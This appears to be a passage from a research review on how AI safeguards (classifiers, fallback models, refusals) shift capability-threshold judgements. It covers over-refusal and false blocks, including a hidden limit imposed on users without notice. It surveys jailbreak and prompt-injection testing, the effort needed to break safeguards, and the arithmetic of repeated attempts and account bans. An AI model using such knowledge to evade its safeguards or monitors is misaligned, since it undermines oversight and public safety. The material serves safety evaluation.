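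How a tester counts refusals shifts the result by a few points. SecureBio excluded refused questions when it ran the test on a pre-release Astra and got 57.8%, between OpenAI's unadjusted and adjusted figures. All these scores are far above the expert average, so a better choice of version would not have changed anyone's classification on this test. The choice did matter on the tacit-knowledge test, where the score was much closer to the threshold.

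Companies also judge similar tasks by different standards, so one can record a notable result where another records a miss. Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with the firm Dyno Therapeutics on predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly. Anthropic counts a result as notable if the model, by reasoning alone, beats a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available model trained on proteins. Mythos 5 did so, as had every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 labelled examples and set the bar at a rank correlation of 0.600 between predicted and measured results. Astra scored 0.528, above ESM-2's 0.288 but below the bar. The two set-ups differ too much to rank the models against each other.

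### Thresholds worded as ability and thresholds worded as harm

The companies differ more in cybersecurity, where they do not agree on what a threshold should measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording. OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold describes the result of a model's help with high-impact attacks. The help must be enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI, a baseline that OpenAI's cyber levels do not specify.

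A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model may be able to automate an attack but add little harm because skilled criminals already carry out that attack cheaply. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart in the Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies that Anterola and colleagues reviewed.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold. An earlier version had listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold, and Anthropic then dropped the category. Four months after version 3.0, Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two cyber tiers and added safeguards. The lack of a threshold makes Anthropic's cyber judgements hard to compare with OpenAI's.

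Anterola and colleagues propose converting all such thresholds into expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year, *N*, by the chance that an attempt succeeds, *P*, and the harm a success does, *h*. They calculate this with and without AI, then add up the differences across all routes. They multiply the total by an exposure factor, *s*, which depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through an interface has an *s* of 1, access for selected users has a lower value, and open weights can have a higher one.

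Because of the exposure factor, *s*, whether a model crosses a threshold defined by harm depends on which version is assessed. Suppose a model would add $10 billion of harm a year under public access, and the threshold is $5 billion. The model would exceed the threshold if released publicly. If restricted access gives an *s* of 0.2, the added harm is $2 billion, and the same weights fall below the threshold. A threshold defined by ability gives the same result in both cases. Thresholds defined by harm could therefore produce different crossing dates for a safeguarded system and its unsafeguarded version, even if their weights are identical.

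This fits the idea of risk better but would be very hard to apply with current data. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors themselves for illustration, and they describe the evidence on release conditions as the weakest part of their model. Their starting point is also uncertain. The estimate they use for worldwide cybercrime damage without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In biology, they found too little evidence to propose a number. Stelling and colleagues found a related weakness in the companies' own policies, which often use words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. An outsider can rerun a hacking test to check a claim about ability, but can't check a claim about severe additional harm without knowing what the company counts as severe.

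## How much do safeguards take away from an ordinary user?

An "ordinary" user here means a customer who doesn't try to get past the safeguards. Running the same tasks on the same weights with the safeguards on and off would directly measure how much that user loses. Developers seldom publish such pairs of scores for hazardous work. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 come closest, though the company left out most of Fable 5's scores in hacking and biology, where they matter most.

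### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Fable 5 as customers get it. At launch, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered Fable 5's blocked requests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of an attack on Chrome's V8 engine, out of 16 (ExploitBench) | 10.75 | Not scored | 5.56 |
| Working attacks on a stripped-down Firefox | 88.4% | Not scored | 8.8% |
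| Serious memory flaws found and exploited in open-source software | 32.4% | Not scored | 18.2% |
| Known software flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | Not scored | 78.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 56% | Not scored | 47% |
| Biology data problems that human experts failed to solve | 46.1% | Not scored | 40.0% |
| Errors found and fixed in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | Not scored | 59.6% |
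| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Operating a desktop computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

Outside the blocked fields, the safeguards take away almost nothing. Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 at operating a computer and comes within half a point of it at repairing software. The loss is larger on the command-line test, where the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts and handed the rest of the work to Opus 4.8. The overall score fell by 3.7 points. If the other attempts went as well as they did for Mythos 5, the interrupted ones scored about 18 points lower than they would have without safeguards (3.7 divided by 0.209). That is much more than the 5.3 points by which Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 on the whole test. The interrupted tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or changing models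 midway may itself lower scores. Some of the difference could also be chance.

Anthropic did not score Fable 5 on hacking. It reasoned that because the classifiers fire consistently on all its cyber tests, Fable 5 must perform almost identically to Opus 4.8. The best evidence for this comes from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and counts the stages it completes towards a full attack. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. If the flagged attempts earned Opus 4.8's average score and the other three earned Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would average 5.60 stages, against 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

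That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so Opus 4.8 might build on useful work from the stronger model. The early turns probably contribute little, because Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress in its cyber tests when set to stop at a block instead of falling back. On the other hand, Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards. Anthropic switched them off to get the ExploitBench score, but they would apply to a customer whose request falls back.

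If the inference holds, the customer loses the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which varies a great deal from task to task. On the Firefox test, the success rate would fall from nine in ten to less than one in ten. On reproducing known flaws, it would fall by less than six points. The losses would differ this much even if the classifier worked equally well on both tasks.

Anthropic mentions a Fable 5 result for only one biology test, which asks questions about figures from biology papers. It reports that Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5, which scored 88.9% without tools, but does not say by how much. It attributes the drop to classifiers flagging biological images. Reading a published chart is harmless, so the lower score seems to reflect wrongly blocked questions rather than weaker skill.

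The three biology rows in the table show gaps of six to nine points, much smaller than the gap on Firefox. Opus 4.8 also scores more than twice the expert average of 22% on the virology test, so a customer whose virology question is sent to Opus 4.8 still has more than a novice's resources. Protection at CB-1, Anthropic's lower biological threshold, therefore has to come mainly from the older, narrower classifiers for weapons-related requests that Anthropic runs on all its recent frontier models. Anthropic added the broader classifiers and the fallback in order to restrict advanced research skills, which matter more for CB-2.

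### How the fallback model sets the date

Suppose a threshold is 60 points on some test. A new top model scores 75, and its developer sends every request in the field it tests to an older model that scores 40. The top model's weights have crossed the threshold, but customers only get help from a model that scores below it. Six months later the developer switches the fallback to a newer mid-range model that scores 62. The safeguarded system crosses the threshold that day, although the top model has not changed.

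If a fallback model handles every hazardous request, launching the top model never gives the public the hazardous ability. If the fallback was already above the threshold, its customers had the ability before the launch. Otherwise, the public gains it only when a better fallback arrives or a mid-range model that crosses the threshold goes on sale by itself.

Anthropic has already made such a switch in biology. Blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8 by 7 August, when the company published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page that also covers Fable 5.1. The safeguarded system therefore has two fallback models, and Anthropic upgraded the one for biology before releasing a successor to Fable 5.

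Anthropic has not said that this took Fable 5 over any threshold. It says Opus 5 has less biological ability than Fable 5 and could not help a malicious user as much. That may be right overall, but Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on RNA design when neither had earlier attempts to learn from. On such work, a customer whose request falls back to Opus 5 may now lose almost nothing, if Opus 5's own classifiers let the request through.

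Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also fall back to Opus 4.8 when their classifiers flag riskier offensive cyber requests. Opus 4.8's capability therefore sets the level of help customers get with much of the offensive work they request from four newer models. If Anthropic replaced it with a stronger fallback model, all four could cross a cyber threshold on the same day.

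Some customers have no fallback model, either because they use the API without setting one up or because they have turned off automatic switching in Anthropic's apps. Fable 5 gives these customers no help with a blocked request, so for them it would not cross the threshold even when the fallback model did. This adds little protection, because they can usually send the request to an Opus model themselves.

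### An early comparison, from March 2025

Before fallback, a blocked user usually got nothing, so researchers measured how often a model complied. Bowen and colleagues tested four commercial models on the chemistry questions they also gave to Llama. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge and 39 open-ended ones to measure compliance.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
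|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | About 45% | 10–15% |

The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, knew about equally much chemistry, but GPT-4o answered dangerous requests three to five times as often. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have judged them equally hazardous to release. Bowen and colleagues considered what a regulator might conclude at different thresholds. If 60% accuracy were too high, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be acceptable behind a controlled interface. If accuracy up to 80% were tolerable, all four models might be fit for release, though GPT-4o's compliance would still be a reason for concern about its successors.

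The sample is too small to rank the three cautious models, although GPT-4o clearly differs from them. A rate of 10–15% means four to six answers out of 39, and with five the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. Bowen and colleagues also had no helpful-only versions of the commercial models. They estimated knowledge by giving the safeguarded systems multiple-choice questions, which they almost never refused, so the accuracy figures are a lower bound on the models' underlying capability. All four models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

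### What classifiers let through

A classifier can recognise a hazardous project only after enough of it is visible. The 27 turns on ExploitBench give some idea of the delay, even though that task was plainly about attacking software from the start. A harmful project can also consist mostly of steps that students and engineers take every day, and if these arrive in separate conversations, each check may cover only one of them. The trained model can help somewhat when the steps arrive in the same conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user requested the pieces of a covert influence campaign one by one. Because the whole sequence was in one conversation, Mythos 5 could refuse the later pieces based on what the earlier ones already added up to.

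Many kinds of harm fall outside the fields that Fable 5's new classifiers cover. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, in seven languages. Mythos 5 avoided helping with the harm 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. On these requests, the protection comes from the model's weights, and Fable 5's extra safeguards don't measurably increase it.

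In some of those areas, the interface a customer uses matters far more than whether the model is Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's consumer app adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time with that prompt and 58% of the time through the API without it. Mythos 5 did so 54% of the time without it. "Post-mitigation" is therefore too vague a label even for a single product, because two Fable 5 customers can have quite different safeguards.

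Developers also permit some uses that could cause harm because most people who want them have good reasons. Fable 5 may help with routine cybersecurity, and Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, which is as useful to an attacker as to the programmer who has to fix them. The line is harder to draw in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse. Once a developer allows a type of request, misuse of it no longer counts as a classifier error, so the rate of missed requests could be low even if there is a good deal of harmful use.

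### Who pays for the false blocks

According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly, in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. Most of these triggers were probably unnecessary, because attackers are rare. If one session in 10,000 involved a real attempt at serious harm, and the safeguards triggered in 500 of those 10,000, then at least 499 of the 500 would have involved no such attempt.

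Some users also see far more fallbacks than the average. At launch, a biologist saw one on most professional questions, while someone drafting letters might never see one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Users can also trigger one without typing anything suspicious, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

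Anthropic's standard test for excessive refusals suggests that safeguards interfere much less with legitimate use. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of sensitive but legitimate requests through the API, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. The test may count a reply from the fallback model as an answer, or its prompts may include little research biology or security work. Either way, it doesn't measure what Fable 5's users complained about.

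At launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective on work that it identified as frontier language-model development, without telling the affected users. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software, described a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback. A hidden limit also makes outside testing unreliable, because a tester who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguard has suppressed it.

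In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the rules that define hazardous content to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help clinicians with more of their work. It still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5, and Anthropic advises professional biologists and drug developers against relying on Fable 5.

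The 85% measures only the benefit of the change. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate for harmful requests that now get through. Anthropic also defines false positives narrowly. A vaccine researcher's request that involves growing a dangerous virus is dual-use, so blocking it counts as correct. Safeguards therefore obstruct more legitimate science than any false-positive rate measures.

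Fable 5.1, released in September, produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says its safeguards still trigger more easily than those of Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cyber because the new model is better at hacking, and the help page implies that false positives are now more common in cyber than in biology. Anthropic charges for some biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, explaining that its biology classifiers are among its most accurate. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at the same stage.

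## How hard are the safeguards to break?

Refusals and fallbacks stop customers who accept them, but someone determined to get a hazardous answer will look for a jailbreak. The harder jailbreaks are to find, the longer a safeguarded system can stay below a threshold that its weights have passed. Testers have several ways to estimate the time or money an attacker must spend to get hazardous requests answered despite the safeguards, but each method leaves something out.

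The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of how well safeguards hold up against an attacker who can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. The number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a better measure of the effort required, but it depends heavily on who the experts are and which methods they already know. It also covers only the first person to find the jailbreak. Anyone who gets a copy can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

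The average amount spent to find each jailbreak is useful for comparing models that one team attacked with the same tools, but it usually omits the cost of building those tools. The number of jailbreaks found depends on how many candidates the testers tried, and an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Testers can also measure the share of hazardous questions that a jailbroken system answers, which shows how widely a method works but not whether the answers are correct.

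### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the broadest set of results. The institute is a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers. By then, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

The effort needed to break the safeguards varied widely between two systems. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a public method against the first. Against the second, released six months later, experts had to invent a new method and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort for a similar rate of compliance. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

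The 40-fold difference comes from comparing only two systems, too few to establish a trend. The UK AI Security Institute also found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. The difference is therefore better evidence of what a developer can achieve with effort than of how fast the industry is improving. The institute attributes the gains to extra layers of protection, such as classifiers, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks.

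Protection in one field may not extend to another. Xander Davies, who leads a team at the institute that does this testing, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer's claim that its model is hard to jailbreak is therefore incomplete unless it names the field. Across the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, though Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

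The institute has seen little sign that more capable models resist manipulation better, even though they might be expected to recognise it more easily. It compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't count on greater capability to make its next model safer. The institute needed very little time to break the safeguards on open-weight models.

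### What FAR.AI found for 58 dollars

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested several companies' flagship models in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A computer assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They screened candidate jailbreaks in stages to avoid running every candidate on every request. A candidate had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 others. They tested the remaining candidates on all 72 requests in that field and counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. Passing in one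 field was enough, which is a looser standard than requiring success in all five.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

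About one in 16 random candidates worked on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an expert chose the candidates, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Skill matters a great deal, but an unskilled attacker could compensate against these two models by trying more candidates. The expert mostly exploited weak fields that the random search had already exposed.

Timm and colleagues assume in their dollar figures that the attacker has their tools, so a newcomer would not pay the same price. For anyone without the tools, they recommend using the costs only as a relative comparison. They report that costs differ more than a hundredfold between models. The upper end of that range is a lower bound, because nobody found a jailbreak there.

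The automated graders probably undercounted successful jailbreak responses. Three graders had to agree before a response counted as a success. When the researchers checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of the successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, the graders missed 33% of successes, so with evenly spread misses even a perfect jailbreak would average about 67%. The misses can't be spread evenly, because the older Grok 4.3 had 10 universal jailbreaks in biology. They may be concentrated in borderline answers. Still, the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence that the weakness was fixed than it appears.

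In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, so an upgrade can strengthen safeguards in one field without strengthening them in others. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also may not apply to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both came out in September, after these tests.

Testing also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in July 2025 OpenAI deployed a layered system with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user.

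### Attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. To test them, it wrote a series of offensive tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, including building ransomware and breaking into a target system. A failure would therefore normally mean that the safeguards had worked, since the model had the necessary skill.

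Several groups attacked the safeguards before the June release. Some tested Fable 5, and others tested Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Attackers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
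| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five more on another | One Firefox attack and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
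| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The bounty's 100,000 attempts are weaker evidence than they appear, because most must have been brief. They took a thousand hours in total, an average of 36 seconds each. Participants also couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule limited how many people attacked Fable 5 itself.

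The UK institute's smaller effort got further. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The work was still under way at launch. The institute warned against comparing these times with its results on other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The difference between "a few hours" for Fable 5 and the earlier seven hours therefore doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker.

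Anthropic built its automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker got Opus 4.7, with its default safeguards, to complete 73% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. The comparison is useful because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same. Anthropic thinks the 5% reflects simple tasks with legitimate uses more than a serious weakness, but it is still trying to lower the figure.

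Trajectory Labs first developed its successful method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work again on the launch version. This suggests roughly how long an update delays an attacker who already has a working method. An update can be worth making even if jailbreaks remain possible, provided the developer can release updates faster than attackers adapt.

Together, these tests support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were extremely difficult to break at launch, at least for long tasks, and its admission that breaking them was possible. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own account, and much of the testing used a stand-in for Fable 5.

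### What "none found" can establish

When testers find no jailbreak, they can still put an upper limit on how common working jailbreaks are among candidates of the kind they tried. If a share *p* of such candidate jailbreaks would work, the chance that *n* independent candidates all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* failures the testers can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

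For FAR.AI's 1,000 random candidates, that limit is 0.3%. Someone drawing more candidates at random from the same collection should expect to need at least about 330 to find one that works on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 16 for Grok 4.5. The collection may contain no working candidate for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, in which case the search would never succeed.

The calculation does not cover other kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, which an attacker writes in advance and does not adjust to the target's replies. They left out adaptive attacks because of the expense, though they noted that these can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. Their test was therefore least informative about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where adaptive attacks matter most.

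Two sound tests of Opus 4.8 gave very different results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any field, including cyber, but Anthropic's automated attacker got the model to complete more than half of the offensive tasks. FAR.AI sent prepared messages and graded the text that came back, while Anthropic's attacker worked towards one task at a time and could start again after a block. FAR.AI was also looking for a single method that worked on most requests, which an attacker with one target doesn't need.

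The public bounty has a similar limit. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which by the same arithmetic implies that this crowd would need at least 330 hours on average to find one. A more skilled group could be much faster, and the arithmetic treats attempts as random draws, although people learn from failed ones. The result also applies only to the safeguards as they stood on the day of the test. For dating a threshold crossing, the first confirmed universal jailbreak shows only that one existed by that date, since somebody may have found one earlier and kept it private.

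### Is a jailbroken model as capable as the helpful-only version?

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and introduced a way to measure it. Few people have the expertise to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers trained or instructed models to refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and checked their responses against the known answers.

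The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the model's accuracy before it was made to refuse, and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. *J* leaves out the questions the model still refuses, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from the jailbreak's success rate.

Eight kinds of jailbreak reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, but one jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. In another case, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but answered 7 kilograms when the right answer was 20. A test that counted only refusals would have scored that answer as a success for the attacker.

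Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. The loss of accuracy also did not shrink as Llama models grew from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. In 2025, a developer could reasonably have argued that many jailbreaks would leave an attacker with a less capable model, though even then some preserved nearly all of its ability.

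Later results have weakened that argument. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried 10 ways of asking and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%.

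The two studies reached different conclusions about whether better models lose less performance when jailbroken, but they compared different sets of models. The Llama models were from one generation and differed mainly in size. The Claude models also differed in generation and in how much they reasoned before answering. Zhu and colleagues checked some of the answers and found that stronger models better understood requests that a jailbreak had disguised, which explains part of the improvement.

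Even the 7.7% average may overstate the protection, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and an attacker would use one that does. The strongest attack in the study got at least 23 of 25 harmful biology prompts (92–100%) past the classifiers on three Claude models, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Refining the attack to evade the classifiers better did not make the answers worse. This success in biology did not carry over easily to Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's later tests, Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying the same technique on them and found no universal jailbreak.

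The UK AI Security Institute's results agree with the newer study. Its universal jailbreaks drew out prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. So for questions that a model can answer in one reply, a successful jailbreak now gives an attacker nearly everything the helpful-only version would. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few points of ordinary Opus 4.5 on four of the five question sets, which means an attacker who broke the safeguards would have been about one release behind someone with unrestricted access.

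That may not be true of work with many steps. Accuracy tended to fall more on questions that required more reasoning, although five sets of questions are too few to be sure of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself. Some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Since this version had no trained refusals, the loss presumably came from the jailbreak itself. Nobody has yet shown whether the strongest attacks would reduce performance as much on such tasks, or whether newer models would be affected less.

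The difference matters most for hacking, where an attacker often needs the model to complete a long operation. By the time Fable 5 was released, the UK institute had obtained only parts of such operations from it. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete Anthropic's test tasks, so a jailbreak that succeeds on a task shows that the attacker got past the safeguards, but not that the attacker obtained the skills that set Mythos 5 apart from those older models.

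## How do jailbreak rates change the risk?

Repeated attempts can make even an unreliable jailbreak dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts but only about 10% over 10. When the chance is this small, it is close to the success rate *p* times the number of attempts *k*. Cutting the number of attempts tenfold therefore protects about as well as cutting the success rate tenfold, so account bans, which limit attempts, matter as much as the success rate.

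Suppose an attacker has a method that works 1% of the time, and each attempt takes a minute. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, which is less than two hours' work. Now suppose the developer bans an account after 10 failures. Each account gives a 9.6% chance of success, so the attacker loses between nine and ten accounts on average before succeeding. If identity checks make each replacement account take a day to obtain, the attack takes more than a week on average.

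Bans work best against unreliable methods, because a method that works 1% of the time leaves about 99 failures in the developer's logs for every success, while one that works 90% of the time leaves very few. A ban has no effect on someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but models refuse some requests much more reliably than others. If half of all hazardous requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never succeed, the average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has answers to only 43% of them, and more attempts can't raise that share above 50%.

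Real data follow a similar pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. The formula worked well for any one prompt, but the average over all the prompts rose much more slowly, because attempts on a small share of them had extremely low success rates and kept failing long after the rest had succeeded. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, where the average did not slow in this way because the attack eventually worked on every prompt.

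Developers publish more figures on repeated attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. This differs from a user asking for hazardous help, but the figures show how inaccurate the simple formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's figures for that model. VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for the two newest models.

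| Claude model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The tests differ, so the table can't rank the models. In every row, the formula overestimates the attacker's success, and the error is largest with many attempts. With safeguards on, the Opus 4.6 figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

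In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a better rule for large numbers of attempts. They assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which all *N* attempts fail then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by the same factor. For Opus 4.5, the share fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. If prompt injection followed the same rule, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time.

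From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who fixes weaknesses in order of their single-attempt success rates could therefore start with the wrong one.

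Attempts can also fail together because they use the same idea. Timm and colleagues contrast a model that has one weakness, which ten similar jailbreaks exploit, with a model that has ten separate weaknesses, each exploited by a different jailbreak. Both have ten working jailbreaks, but the second model is more exposed and harder to repair, since one fix might stop all ten jailbreaks on the first.

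An attacker can learn from earlier attempts, so the fiftieth may be more likely to succeed than the first. But the developer may have retrained the classifiers by then.

The formula also treats one success as enough, but many harmful projects need many answers. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. Suppose a project needs 90 answers and the attacker gets one try at each. A jailbreak that works 99% of the time gets all 90 answers only 40% of the time, and one that works 95% of the time gets them all only 1% of the time. Attackers can usually try again, though, so an unreliable jailbreak mostly just delays them.

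### From evasion time to risk

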